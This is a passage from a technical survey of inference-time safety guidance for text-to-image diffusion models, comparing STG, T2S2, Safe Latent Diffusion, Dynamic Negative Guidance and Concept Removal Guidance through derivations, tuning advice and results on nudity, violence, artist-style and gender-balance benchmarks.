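| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

At a distance of 1.5, the misshapen function makes SDG's push 4.5 times too strong but changes STG's by only a tenth. STG's push would also be 4.5 times too strong if it used the logarithm, so its robustness in this example comes from dropping the logarithm, not from working on the embedding. Near the safest point, the two methods are about equally sensitive to the function's shape. The test doesn't show how much the embedding contributes with real images, where J Jᵀ filters the gradient in a way that can't be seen in two dimensions.

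Dropping the logarithm can also make STG's push too weak, as the first row shows. At a distance of 2, where the prompt's cloud is centred, g₂ is so close to zero that its slope almost vanishes, and STG's push is about 50 times weaker with g₂ than with g₁. SDG pushes the least safe images too hard, which can spoil them, while STG may barely push them, which leaves them unsafe. This weakness arises only when the safety function flattens out for very harmful images. A sum of detector confidences does not flatten in the same way, though each confidence can saturate near 1.

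For the same reason, STG cannot be exact even with g₁. The correct push at a given noise level is proportional to the distance from the safest point, but STG multiplies that distance by g₁. At ᾱ_t = 0.25, the ρ that gives the right push is about 5.6 at a distance of 2, 2.3 at a distance of 1.5 and 1.3 at a distance of 1. No constant ρ gives the right push at every distance, so STG can be only approximately "unbiased".

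The missing logarithm makes STG easier to use in practice. The safety function g can take negative values, as the artist score does, without rescaling, and adding a constant to g has no effect.

### Removing an artist's style

The artist-style experiment used five famous artists and five modern artists, with 20 prompts for each artist. The safeguard targeted Van Gogh in the famous group and Kelly McKernan in the modern group. A good safeguard lowers GPT-4o's accuracy in naming the target artist without changing its accuracy for the other four in the group. Na and colleagues also measured the LPIPS distance between images made with and without the safeguard, which should be high for the target and low for the others.

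The table includes DUO, SAFREE and UCE, a method that edits the model's attention weights.

| Safeguard | Van Gogh recognised | Others recognised | LPIPS, others | McKernan recognised | Others recognised | LPIPS, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 89% | – | 90% | 71% | – |
| DUO | 60% | 90% | 0.17 | 55% | 70% | 0.26 |
| UCE | 45% | 95% | 0.18 | 35% | 73% | 0.17 |
| SAFREE | 45% | 75% | 0.25 | 25% | 71% | 0.46 |
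| SDG | 30% | 83% | 0.09 | 30% | 68% | 0.11 |
| STG | 30% | 85% | 0.08 | 10% | 65% | 0.10 |

With STG, GPT-4o's recognition of Van Gogh fell from 100% to 30%, while its recognition of the other four artists fell from 89% to 85%. GPT-4o could not answer "none of these", so random guessing would name the right artist 20% of the time. On 20 images, 30% is six correct answers, only two more than expected by chance, so the removal is about as complete as this test can show.

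STG and SDG were practically tied on Van Gogh. On McKernan, STG did clearly better, with two images recognised against six for SDG. It also changed the target's images much more, with an LPIPS of 0.58 against 0.42. The McKernan experiment used a ρ of 15, three times the value for Van Gogh, and a threshold that permits updates even when the image resembles "art" somewhat more than the artist's name.

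The two measures of side effects give different results for STG. It altered the other artists' images the least by LPIPS in both groups. Yet GPT-4o recognised the other modern artists in only 65% of cases, the lowest rate in the comparison, against 71% without a safeguard. The difference is about five images in 80, so chance could explain it. Recognition is also an imperfect measure of preservation, because UCE raised it from 89% to 95% in the famous group while changing the images about twice as much as STG did.

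### Balancing gender across images

Na and colleagues tested their gender-balance score on farmers as well as nurses, with 250 images per setting. The safety function is

g(x₀) = −(m − f)²

where m and f are the image's CLIP similarities to the male and female descriptions. Its gradient is −2(m − f)(∇m − ∇f). An image that CLIP associates strongly with one gender gets a strong push towards the other, and the push fades to nothing when the two similarities are equal. If an image overshoots, the push changes direction.

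| | Nurses, male-presenting | Farmers, male-presenting |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0% | 98.4% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 17.2% | 68.4% |
| ρ = 1.0 | 23.2% | 66.8% |
| ρ = 1.5 | 46.8% | 60.8% |

The nurses came close to an even split at ρ = 1.5. Most of the change for farmers came with the weakest guidance, and tripling ρ from there moved the share by less than eight points, but for nurses the largest jump came between 1.0 and 1.5. So someone who wanted balanced images would have to tune ρ for each occupation and count the results.

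Na and colleagues call the study preliminary and suggest adding constraints on whole groups of images. Image fidelity falls as ρ rises, so achieving the near-even split for nurses also lowered image quality.

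## Setting the threshold and the update frequency

STG has three settings. The update scale ρ sets the size of each update, and the threshold τ determines which images get one. The update step ratio γ is the share of sampling steps at which the program may make an update, and it has the most influence on the amount of computation.

STG keeps each updated embedding, so the total change grows with both ρ and the number of updates. Someone who doubles γ may therefore need a smaller ρ. A larger ρ can save time, because the harm score drops below τ sooner and the remaining steps need no update.

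The threshold τ also determines when guidance stops. If people still find an image harmful when its score is just below τ, raising ρ will not help, because the program makes no further updates. It therefore makes sense to set τ before ρ.

These are the values that Na and colleagues used with Stable Diffusion v1.4:

| Target | ρ | τ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 0.5 to 1.8 | 0.01 to 0.2 | 0.8 |
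| Violence | 0.1 to 3 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Van Gogh's style | 5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Kelly McKernan's style | 15 | −0.07 | 0.6 |

The thresholds are on different scales. For nudity, τ applies to a sum of detector confidences, so at 0.01 almost any detection triggers an update. For artists, it applies to a difference between two similarities, which is neutral at zero. SDG rescales its artist score so that the neutral point is 0.5, and therefore needs thresholds of 0.5 and 0.485 for the same two artists.

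### A tuning procedure

Na and colleagues recommend choosing γ to fit the acceptable running time, typically between 0.6 and 0.8, and τ to fit the scale of the safety function. They use ρ to trade safety against preservation of the original image. Their advice suggests the following procedure:

1. Generate images without guidance from harmless and harmful prompts, and record the harm score of the clean-image estimate at every step where an update could take place.
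2. Set τ between the scores of the two groups.
3. Choose γ from the time budget.
4. Raise ρ from a small value until the defense success rate is high enough, and check at each value how much the harmless images change.

The first item calls for clean-image estimates because the program will compare these, and not the finished images, with τ.

The choice of τ also depends on how many times the program checks each image. If τ is the 99th percentile of the harmless scores at individual steps, each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. Over 40 independent checks, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. Neighbouring steps give similar scores, so the real figure should be lower, but a single false alarm is enough to change the embedding for the rest of the run. A safer method is to take the highest score from each harmless run and choose τ from those.

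The scores of harmful and harmless images often overlap, so no threshold separates the two groups completely. The choice depends on whether it is worse for the service to miss a harmful image or spoil a harmless one.

For the third item, suppose a batch of four images takes 15.8 seconds without guidance and the operator can accept 30 seconds, which leaves 14.2 seconds for guidance. Based on the timings below, each updated step adds roughly 0.7 to 1.1 seconds. The operator can therefore fit 13 to 20 updates, or a γ of about 0.26 to 0.40 with 50 sampling steps.

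STG uses the raw gradient, so ρ has to be tuned from scratch for each score. Normalising the gradient, as Na and colleagues do in DATE, could let one starting value work for several kinds of harm.

### The cost of a check and the cost of an update

At every step where γ allows an update, the program has to decode the clean-image estimate and run the scorer on it. If the harm score reaches τ, the program must also compute the gradient and then predict the noise again with the new embedding. For one image, the total time is roughly

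T · t_denoise + γT · t_score + n · t_update

where T is the number of sampling steps and n is the number of updates. n is at most γT, and it is zero for an image that never reaches the threshold. A lower γ therefore saves time on every request, while a well-chosen τ mainly saves time on harmless ones.

Memory use does not follow this formula because the program can discard the stored intermediate results after each update. One update therefore needs almost as much memory as forty. The program must also store these results before checking whether the score reaches τ, or else repeat the network pass when it does.

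Na and colleagues measured time and memory for batches of four images. "Half" means half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32. τ is in quotation marks because the label is probably wrong.

| Safeguard | Precision | Seconds per batch | Memory (GB) | Defense success | Prior preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full | 15.8 | 8.23 | 8% | – |
| SAFREE | Full | 23.2 | 13.6 | 36% | 0.73 |
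| STG, ρ = 2.0, "τ" = 0.15 | Full | 23.9 | 45.4 | 79% | 0.90 |
| STG, ρ = 2.0, "τ" = 0.15 | Half | 14.0 | 22.8 | 79% | 0.89 |
| STG, ρ = 2.0, "τ" = 0.40 | Full | 30.4 | 45.4 | 88% | 0.84 |
| STG, ρ = 2.0, "τ" = 0.40 | Half | 20.7 | 22.8 | 92% | 0.84 |
| STG, ρ = 0.5, "τ" = 0.80 | Full | 50.8 | 45.4 | 92% | 0.84 |
| STG, ρ = 0.5, "τ" = 0.80 | Half | 35.0 | 22.8 | 91% | 0.84 |

In full precision, STG took 1.5 to 3.2 times as long as unguided sampling and needed 5.5 times as much memory. The memory may be the greater obstacle, since 45.4 GB is more than most consumer graphics cards have. Switching to half precision halved memory use and reduced the time by 31% to 41%. It changed the defense success rate by at most four percentage points, or about four images if this test used the 95 Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts, as the rest of the sensitivity analysis did.

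Sampling took 14.0 seconds with guidance in half precision and 15.8 seconds without guidance in full precision. This does not show that guidance adds no time, because the unguided run would presumably also be faster in half precision.

Only 8% of the unguided images were safe, so nearly every image in this test needed updates. Harmless prompts should take less time, though they still require the checks. Most of the extra time probably goes into computing the gradient through the diffusion network, since Modular Energy Steering, which skips that computation, adds only 2.7 seconds per image for 50 checks.

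### A mislabelled column and two update windows

In the table, the running time and the defense success rate both rise with τ, even though a higher threshold permits fewer updates and should shorten the run. The change in ρ cannot explain this, because the first two STG settings have the same ρ and their running times still differ by 6.5 seconds in full precision.

Both trends make sense if the column actually contains γ. With 50 sampling steps, the full-precision times would then break down as follows:

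| Value in the column | Steps with updates | Extra seconds | Extra seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 1.08 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 14.6 | 0.73 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 35.0 | 0.88 |

The compute per step is fairly constant, as expected if almost every permitted step leads to an update. Even under this interpretation, the value of τ in these runs is unknown.

If the table is correct, twenty updates at ρ = 2.0 gave about the same safety and prior preservation as forty updates at ρ = 0.5, in 60% of the time. When time is limited, a few strong updates may therefore work better than many weak ones, and the usual γ of 0.6 to 0.8 may be higher than necessary.

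The STG paper also defines the update window in two different ways. In the text, γ = 0.8 means updates from step 5 to step 45 of 50, which is 80% of the steps. In the algorithm, updates run from (1 − γ)T to γT, which is step 10 to step 40, or only 60%. The gap widens as γ decreases. At γ = 0.6, the window is steps 10 to 40 in the text and steps 20 to 30 in the algorithm. Below γ = 0.5, the algorithm's window is empty.

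If the column in the cost table contains γ, the algorithm's window would have allowed no updates at 0.15 and 0.40, yet both settings made the images much safer. The text's version would then be correct, and the window would run from (1 − γ)T/2 to (1 + γ)T/2. Nothing else in the paper confirms either correction, so anyone reproducing these results should count the steps that include an update.

### Thresholds on newer models

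To see whether STG works beyond Stable Diffusion v1.4, Na and colleagues varied τ on five other models. They used Ring-A-Bell's violence prompts and their own CLIP score for violence. Each cell gives the defense success rate, with prior preservation in brackets.

| Model | Sampling steps | No guidance | τ = 0.20 | τ = 0.18 | τ = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 28 | 11% | 28% (0.85) | 53% (0.70) | 70% (0.60) |
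| Stable Diffusion 3 | 28 | 12% | 42% (0.76) | 54% (0.67) | 68% (0.57) |
| SDXL | 50 | 4% | 25% (0.88) | 50% (0.80) | 77% (0.80) |
| PixArt-α | 20 | 8% | 42% (0.78) | 76% (0.56) | – |
| LCM | 4 | 2% | 23% (0.66) | 52% (0.59) | 80% (0.48) |

The models differ a good deal. PixArt-α takes its text embedding from T5, a language model, instead of CLIP. The latent consistency model (LCM) needs only four steps because its developers trained it to jump almost directly to a clean image. STG made all of the models safer, so it does not depend on one architecture or text encoder.

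The defense success rate is very sensitive to the threshold τ. Lowering τ by 0.02 raised it by between 12 and 34 percentage points. At τ = 0.20, most of the harmful images probably never reached the threshold, since prior preservation was 0.85 on FLUX and 0.88 on SDXL. A larger ρ could not have helped with those images. Even at τ = 0.16, GPT-4o still classified between 20% and 32% of the images as unsafe.

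Prior preservation usually fell as safety rose, which is partly unavoidable on harmful prompts. On SDXL, however, the defense success rate rose from 50% to 77% between the two lower thresholds while prior preservation stayed at 0.80. The same change reduced prior preservation by about 0.10 on FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3 and LCM. Na and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Results on COCO captions show the threshold at which the quality of harmless images begins to decline. At τ = 0.20, the CLIP score fell by no more than 0.06 on FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3, SDXL and LCM, and FID rose by no more than 0.27. At τ = 0.16, the CLIP score fell by 0.5 to 1.0 and FID rose by 0.5 to 1.5. PixArt-α's CLIP score had already fallen by 1.2 at τ = 0.18. Some harmless images therefore have harm scores of 0.16 or more.

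This casts doubt on the threshold in the main violence experiments, where τ was 0.05. If everyday scenes can score 0.16 on the same text, nearly every image will exceed 0.05, so the threshold probably exempted almost none of them. The balance between safety and preservation in those runs would then have depended on ρ alone.

### Early, middle or late updates

For a given share of steps, the program could make its updates early or late in sampling. Na and colleagues put the update window in the middle, and their sensitivity test varied its length but not its position. Kim, in *Safety-Guided Flow (Sgf)*, argues for an earlier window. The method pushes samples away from a set of unsafe images, and a mathematical analysis supports a critical period in which this push must be strong. Outside that period, the push should decay to zero to protect image quality. In the experiments, guidance had to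 act early in denoising to be effective.

The two choices conflict less than they seem to. As defined in the text, STG's window at γ = 0.8 opens after 10% of the steps, so it includes much of the early phase. STG also needs a clean-image estimate that a detector can evaluate, whereas SGF compares samples with known unsafe images. The case for updates near the end of sampling is weaker, and moving STG's window earlier without lengthening it would be an easy experiment.

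Models with very few steps leave little room for such choices. Choi and Yoon, in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, note that earlier safety methods largely depend on either steering over many denoising steps or manipulating CLIP prompt embeddings. The LCM results show that STG can work in four steps, but with lower prior preservation. At τ = 0.20, defense success rates were similar on LCM (23%) and SDXL (25%), but prior preservation was 0.66 on LCM and 0.88 on SDXL. With so few steps, each update affects a large part of the denoising, and little sampling remains to correct an overshoot.

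### T2S2: watch, optimise and restart

An update in STG cannot undo what earlier steps have already drawn. T2S2, the method from Sakurai and colleagues, gets around this by starting the image again. It uses the hinge score, which is zero until the image's CLIP similarity to a prohibited concept exceeds τ, and proceeds as follows:

1. Denoise from the starting noise, and compute the hinge score of the clean-image estimate at each step.
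2. If the score stays at zero for the first N_max steps, accept the current embedding.
3. At the first step with a positive score, pause. Keep the noisy latent fixed and take up to K_sub gradient steps on the text embedding, stopping early if the score reaches zero.
4. Go back to the same starting noise with the new embedding and repeat from item 1, for at most K rounds.

The sampler then produces the image with the final embedding. Because the noise is the same, the new image can keep much of the original composition, but the corrected prompt shapes it from the first step.

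N_max, which defaults to 10 of the 28 sampling steps, has a role similar to γ in STG. The strength of the intervention depends on K, K_sub and the learning rate, which together serve the same purpose as ρ.

T2S2 also restricts how the embedding may change. Instead of adjusting every number in c freely, it uses

c′ = c + BA

If c has L vectors of D numbers, B is an L × R matrix and A is an R × D matrix. Their product has rank at most R, so the change to each of the L vectors is a combination of the same R directions. B starts at zero, so the prompt stays unchanged until the first violation. With R = 32 on Stable Diffusion v1.4, the program adjusts 32 × (77 + 768) = 27,040 numbers instead of 77 × 768 = 59,136.

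The optimiser, AdamW, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so the right learning rate (here 0.05) depends less on the scale of the score than STG's ρ does. AdamW also shrinks A and B slightly at every step, which discourages large departures from the prompt.

Sakurai and colleagues tried ranks from 1 to 333 and found that low-rank changes generally balanced safety and image quality better than unrestricted ones. They describe 333 as the sequence length and therefore the maximum rank, but they ran this test on Stable Diffusion v1.4, whose embedding has 77 vectors, so ranks above 77 cannot have added any freedom. In 20 runs of each version on one nudity prompt, the rank-32 changes were concentrated in one or two directions and mostly affected the prompt's actual words. The full-rank changes were weaker and more spread out, including over the padding that fills the rest of the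 embedding.

The gradient passes through the diffusion network only at the step where the program pauses, which limits memory use. The optimisation therefore improves a single clean-image estimate and does not directly control the finished image.

### What a larger budget buys

Sakurai and colleagues report two budgets. The medium one allows three rounds with up to three gradient steps each, and the high one allows five rounds with up to five steps each. The percentages are the shares of images in which NudeNet found an exposed body part, under the paper's broad definition.

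| Model | Budget | I2P | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk | CLIP score, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | None | 9.7% | 72.8% | 62.0% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 25.93 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Medium | 4.1% | 19.7% | 13.9% | 14.0% | 11.9% | 25.28 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | High | 3.2% | 5.4% | 10.1% | 6.9% | 4.9% | 25.25 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | None | 5.9% | 44.8% | 54.4% | 23.0% | 28.1% | 26.29 |
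| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Medium | 3.3% | 16.3% | 13.9% | 8.0% | 12.6% | 26.02 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | High | 2.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.9% | 26.00 |

The high budget made images from harmful prompts considerably safer than the medium one and hardly changed the results for harmless captions. The CLIP score fell by only another 0.02 or 0.03. FID went from 12.23 to 12.92 on v1.4 and from 6.09 to 6.03 on Stable Diffusion 3.5. This is the result to hope for with a hinge score, because an image that never exceeds the threshold gets the same treatment under either budget.

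The maximum number of network evaluations can be calculated from the algorithm, counting the prompted and unprompted predictions of classifier-free guidance as one evaluation. Each round needs at most N_max evaluations to monitor the image and K_sub more to optimise the embedding, and the final image needs 28. The medium budget needs at most 3 × (10 + 3) + 28 = 67 evaluations, and the high budget at most 5 × (10 + 5) + 28 = 103. At most 9 evaluations in the medium budget and 25 in the high budget involve a gradient, compared with up to 40 updates in STG at γ = 0.8.

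On P4D prompts, the median time per image rose from 1.91 seconds with one round of two gradient steps to 7.06 seconds with ten rounds of three. The median for COCO captions stayed at 1.8 to 1.9 seconds, so an operator can raise these limits without slowing down the typical harmless request. But the median does not reflect how long the slower half of requests take. If 40% of harmless captions triggered an optimisation, the median could remain at 1.9 seconds while those users waited several times as long. A service would also need the average and the 95th or 99th percentile.

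T2S2's best threshold range, 0.18 to 0.20, isn't interchangeable with STG's range for violence, although the numbers are similar. T2S2 compares the image with the single word "nudity", and it averages CLIP's embeddings of the image patches instead of using the usual embedding of the whole image. Either difference could shift the similarities by more than the width of the range.

On P4D, Sakurai and colleagues found that intervening adaptively, at the first violation, gave a better trade-off between running time and the share of images with detectable nudity than intervening at fixed steps. A fixed step can come too early to detect anything, or so late that the denoising already done is wasted.

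The adaptive version can still miss harm in two cases. It stops checking after the tenth step, so it can miss harm that becomes visible later, and Sakurai and colleagues list late evidence among the causes of incomplete removal. It also accepts the new embedding after the last permitted round without monitoring another run. Checking the finished image would cover both cases, but it would require one more pass through the scorer.

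## Negative prompting and its adaptive forms

Unlike the guidance methods described so far, which take their gradient from a separate scorer such as NudeNet or CLIP, negative prompting uses only the diffusion model. The model predicts the noise for a text description of the unwanted content, and the sampler steers away from that prediction. The basic form uses the same strength at every step and for every image, but several newer methods adjust the strength during sampling.

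### Two formulas

Let ε_c, ε_∅ and ε_− be the model's noise predictions for the user's prompt, the empty prompt and the unwanted text. The common version of negative prompting, which Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, analyse, puts the unwanted text in place of the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance:

ε̂ = (1 + w) · ε_c − w · ε_−

The other version keeps the empty prompt and subtracts a separate term with its own weight λ:

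ε̂ = ε_∅ + (1 + w) · (ε_c − ε_∅) − λ · Δε, where Δε = ε_− − ε_∅

If λ = w, the ε_∅ terms cancel and the second formula becomes the first. Replacing the empty prompt therefore ties the strength of the negative prompt to that of the prompt. At the usual guidance scale of 7.5, both w and λ are 6.5. A separate term lets an operator choose λ freely, but the network has to make three predictions per step instead of two.

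*Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured 3.20 seconds per image both with and without a negative prompt, which fits the replacement version. *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models* (Chang, Kim and Choi, 2025) used a separate term, and the time rose from 8.0 to 12.0 seconds, the 50% increase that a third prediction should cause.

### The classifier inside the generator

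The argument from Bayes' rule behind classifier-free guidance also works for the unwanted text c⁻. If p(c⁻ | x_t) is the probability that a noisy image x_t matches this text, then its gradient with respect to x_t is given by

∇ log p(c⁻ | x_t) = ∇ log p(x_t | c⁻) − ∇ log p(x_t) ≈ −Δε / √(1 − ᾱ_t)

The difference Δε is thus a rescaled gradient of a classifier implicit in the generator, so negative prompting is a form of classifier guidance. Subtracting λ · Δε from the predicted noise adds −λ · ∇ log p(c⁻ | x_t) to the score, which makes the image less likely to match the unwanted text.

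Negative prompting differs from guidance with an external score in three ways. The guidance signal comes from the generator, so the result depends on how the generator has learned to draw the words in c⁻. The generator computes this signal directly from the noisy latent, without predicting or decoding the finished image. Computing the gradient takes only forward passes, whereas STG runs a backward pass through the network, the decoder and the scorer.

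The drawback is that Δε provides the gradient of the classifier but not its value. For an empty landscape, NudeNet returns zero and guidance stops. But the prediction for "nudity" still differs from the prediction for the empty prompt, so Δε is not zero and the sampler subtracts it anyway. Most adaptive methods try to estimate the missing value.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

An early attempt to make the weight depend on the image came from Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. Their method, SLD, puts twenty kinds of unwanted content into one text, from "hate" to "cruelty", and gives every number in the latent its own weight μ:

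ε̂ = ε_∅ + s · (ε_c − ε_∅ − μ · Δε)

If ε_c − ε_− is below a small margin at that position, the weight is

μ = min(1, S · |ε_c − ε_−|)

and otherwise it is zero. (The paper prints a maximum instead of a minimum, but its text describes clipping the weight at 1.)

The medium setting has S = 1000 and a margin of 0.01. The weight is 0.4 if ε_c is 0.0004 below ε_−, 1 if it is 0.05 below, and 0 if it is 0.05 above. Schramowski and colleagues intend this gate to pick out the parts of the latent where the prompt leads towards the unwanted content. SLD can also leave the first steps unguided so that the composition can form, and it can carry part of each correction over to later steps.

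The strongest setting raises the margin to 1 and S to 5,000, so μ is 1 almost everywhere. Apart from the carried-over corrections, the formula then becomes ε_∅ + s · (ε_c − ε_−). The replacement version of negative prompting is ε_− + s · (ε_c − ε_−), with the same s, so the two differ only in their first term. This fits the researchers' observation that the strongest setting often changes images about as much as a negative prompt does.

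Schramowski and colleagues tested SLD on the 4,703 prompts of I2P, which they introduced in the same paper, with ten images per prompt. Q16 or NudeNet flagged 39% of the images without a safeguard and 18% with a negative prompt. With the four settings of SLD, from weakest to strongest, the share was 29%, 19%, 13% and 9%. The classifiers' false positive rate was also roughly 9%, so the strongest setting may have left few inappropriate images. They also object that if a service uses the negative prompt for safety, its customers can no longer use it for anything else.

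SLD did much worse on prompts designed to get past safeguards. When Choi and colleagues tested it on P4D, 79% of the images were still unsafe at the strongest setting, compared with 34% for negative prompting.

### Why a fixed weight fails

Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, describe SLD's weight as heuristic and derive one from Bayes' rule. The right target is the model's distribution multiplied by 1 − p, where p is short for p(c⁻ | x_t). This is the safe distribution from the first section, with "safe" defined as not matching the unwanted text. The chain rule gives the guidance term:

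∇ log(1 − p) = −p/(1 − p) · ∇ log p

Negative prompting uses ∇ log p but replaces the factor p/(1 − p) with a constant. SFW sampling also drops this factor but compensates with a threshold, which negative prompting doesn't have.

A one-dimensional example shows the consequences. Suppose half of a model's samples come from an allowed cluster centred at −2 and half from a forbidden cluster centred at 2, both with variance 1. The probability that a sample at x is forbidden is then 1/(1 + e^(−4x)). The table compares the push from a fixed weight of 1 with the correct push. A negative value means a push towards the allowed cluster.

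| Position | Probability of being forbidden | Push with fixed weight | Correct push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (centre of allowed cluster) | 0.0003 | −4.0 | −0.001 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 (centre of forbidden cluster) | 0.9997 | −0.001 | −4.0 |

The fixed weight hardly moves forbidden samples and pushes allowed ones hard, which is the reverse of what it should do. The pull back toward the allowed cluster grows in proportion to distance, so the two forces balance at −6, four standard deviations from where the samples should be.

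Koulischer and colleagues found a similar failure in their one-dimensional test, but caution that it may be less drastic for images, which have many more dimensions. Some evidence suggests that the failure does carry over to images. Takagi and Sugiyama (2026), in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, tried to keep Van Gogh's style out of pictures of a café at night. Guidance with a fixed weight reduced the style only at FIDs above 80, while their method reached an FID of 28.

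### Dynamic Negative Guidance

To use the correct factor, a sampler needs p. Koulischer and colleagues' method, Dynamic Negative Guidance (DNG), estimates it from the sampling path. At each step the model predicts where the latent should go next, once without a prompt (m_∅) and once with the unwanted text (m_−). DNG checks which prediction was closer to the latent the sampler actually reached:

log p_(t−1) = log p_t + (‖x_(t−1) − m_∅‖² − ‖x_(t−1) − m_−‖²) / (2σ_t²)

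Suppose p starts at 0.10, the squared distances are 4 without a prompt and 3 with the unwanted text, and σ_t² = 0.5. The logarithm of p rises by 1, so p becomes 0.27 and the weight p/(1 − p) goes from 0.11 to 0.37. If predictions made with the unwanted text keep fitting the path badly, the weight falls towards zero. Koulischer and colleagues observed this with Stable Diffusion when the negative prompt was unrelated to the prompt. They also report that DNG removed a chosen class from the small-image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10 more safely than the methods they compared it with, and with better image quality and balance among the remaining classes.

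Text prompts are harder to handle because, Choi and colleagues argue, "everything except nudity" is not a coherent class, so p is ill-defined. In their tests, the estimate of p usually stayed moderate, so the weight was too small to remove much. Raising a temperature setting from 1 to 2 cut attack success on P4D from 33% to 13%, but it also lowered the CLIP score for harmless captions from 31.0 to 30.5. The factor p/(1 − p) is also very sensitive when p is near 1. Raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the weight from 49 to 99, so practical versions have to cap it.

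### The delayed effect

Even with a well-chosen weight, a negative prompt can take effect at the wrong time. Ban and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion v2 with 30 sampling steps, using cross-attention to see which part of the image each word affected. In one example, attention for the word "glasses" focused on a woman's head within the first four steps when the word was in the prompt, but only at the eighth step when it was in the negative prompt.

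The delay arises because the model makes the two predictions separately from the same noisy latent. The negative prompt doesn't mention a woman, so its prediction can't place the glasses until the positive prompt has produced a face. Averaged over ten pairs of prompts and ten random seeds, the influence of nouns in the negative prompt peaked around step 5, and that of adjectives levelled off around step 10. If the attention reached the right place too late, the object was almost complete and the subtraction changed only details.

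Applying a negative prompt too early can add the object it is meant to exclude. When Ban and colleagues applied "glasses" as a negative prompt in only the first three steps, glasses appeared in an image that would otherwise have had none. They argue that subtracting an object's pattern from a uniform background still leaves that pattern in the latent. The model's prediction then moves towards the object to make the image plausible again. Successive predictions are very similar, so this movement continues after the negative prompt is removed.

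They recommend using the negative prompt only from step 5 to step 15. According to GPT-4V, this removed the target object in 54% of cases, compared with 63% when the negative prompt was active throughout. (The table's caption swaps the two columns, but the ratio printed beside them fits only this reading.) GPT-4V also judged the images with the shorter window to be closer to the originals in 83% of comparisons. This suits image editing, but the nine-point drop in removal is hard to accept in a safeguard. The tests also involved ordinary objects, and no prompt was written to force them into the image.

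### Concept Removal Guidance

Choi and colleagues' Concept Removal Guidance (CRG) replaces the probability p with the concept presence, a score that estimates how strongly the unwanted text applies to the image. This score does not require a definition of "everything else".

Choi and colleagues start from the average of log p(c⁻ | x₀) over the images that the prompt produces. By Bayes' rule, and apart from a constant, this equals the average of

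log p(x₀ | c⁻) − log p(x₀)

It is positive if the images are more likely under the unwanted text than with no text at all. A diffusion model cannot easily compute these likelihoods, but known results express their average difference through noise predictions. Each step contributes an amount proportional to

‖ε_c − ε_∅‖² − ‖ε_c − ε_−‖²

The contribution is large when the prompt's prediction, ε_c, is far from the unprompted prediction, ε_∅, and close to the prediction for the unwanted text, ε_−. If each prediction is a single number, with ε_∅ = 0.2 and ε_− = 1.0, a prompt that gives ε_c = 0.9 contributes (0.9 − 0.2)² − (0.9 − 1.0)² = 0.49 − 0.01 = 0.48. A prompt that gives ε_c = 0.3 contributes −0.48.

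CRG adds up the contributions from past steps and adds k/2 times the current one. The current term serves as a forecast of the finished image, and a larger k gives that forecast more influence. The term compares the clean-image estimates for the three texts. These estimates differ only through their noise predictions, so the program doesn't have to decode them.

The next question is how far to change the prediction. CRG looks for the noise prediction ε* that is closest to ε_c and keeps the presence at or below a threshold τ:

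minimise ½‖ε* − ε_c‖² subject to presence(ε*) ≤ τ

Multiplying out the squares shows that the current contribution equals 2 · ε_cᵀΔε plus a term that does not depend on ε_c. The presence is therefore a linear function of the prediction and changes fastest along Δε. Subtracting ω · Δε lowers it by k · ω · ‖Δε‖². To remove exactly the surplus over the threshold, the weight has to be

ω = (presence − τ) / (k · ‖Δε‖²)

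With a surplus of 2, k = 1 and ‖Δε‖² = 4, the weight is 2/4 = 0.5. The sampler subtracts half of Δε, and the presence falls by 1 × 0.5 × 4 = 2, to the threshold τ. If the presence is at or below τ, the weight is zero and the prediction does not change.

In practice, Choi and colleagues multiply the weight by 1.8 on Stable Diffusion v1.4 because this removed the concept more reliably. In the example, the sampler would subtract 0.9 · Δε, and the presence would end up 1.6 below the threshold. This correction is larger than the constraint requires, but the threshold still determines whether the sampler applies one.

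The settings don't transfer to every model. Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses a k of 16 and a τ of 30. SDXL uses the same k with a τ of 75, while Stable Diffusion 3 needs a k of 1,024 and a τ of 0. The forecast has a large effect on attack success, which rose from 16% to 39% on MMA-Diffusion when Choi and colleagues reduced k from 16 to 2 and scaled τ to match.

### Results and the comparison with STG

The main experiment measured nudity in images generated by Stable Diffusion v1.4. An image counted as unsafe if its NudeNet score exceeded 0.6. FID compares the images generated for 1,000 COCO captions with the unprotected model's images instead of the usual photographs. The Ring-A-Bell column gives results for one of three versions of that prompt set.

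| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | 31.10 | – |
| SLD, strongest setting | 68.5% | 78.8% | 50.7% | 88.5% | 29.31 | 62.59 |
| SAFREE | 36.8% | 52.9% | 27.5% | 61.1% | 31.11 | 55.79 |
| STG | 27.4% | 33.1% | 31.7% | 58.4% | 29.53 | 65.37 |
| Negative prompting | 16.8% | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 30.49 | 51.74 |
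| DNG | 20.0% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 13.9% | 30.79 | 55.97 |
| CRG | 2.1% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 30.85 | 36.05 |

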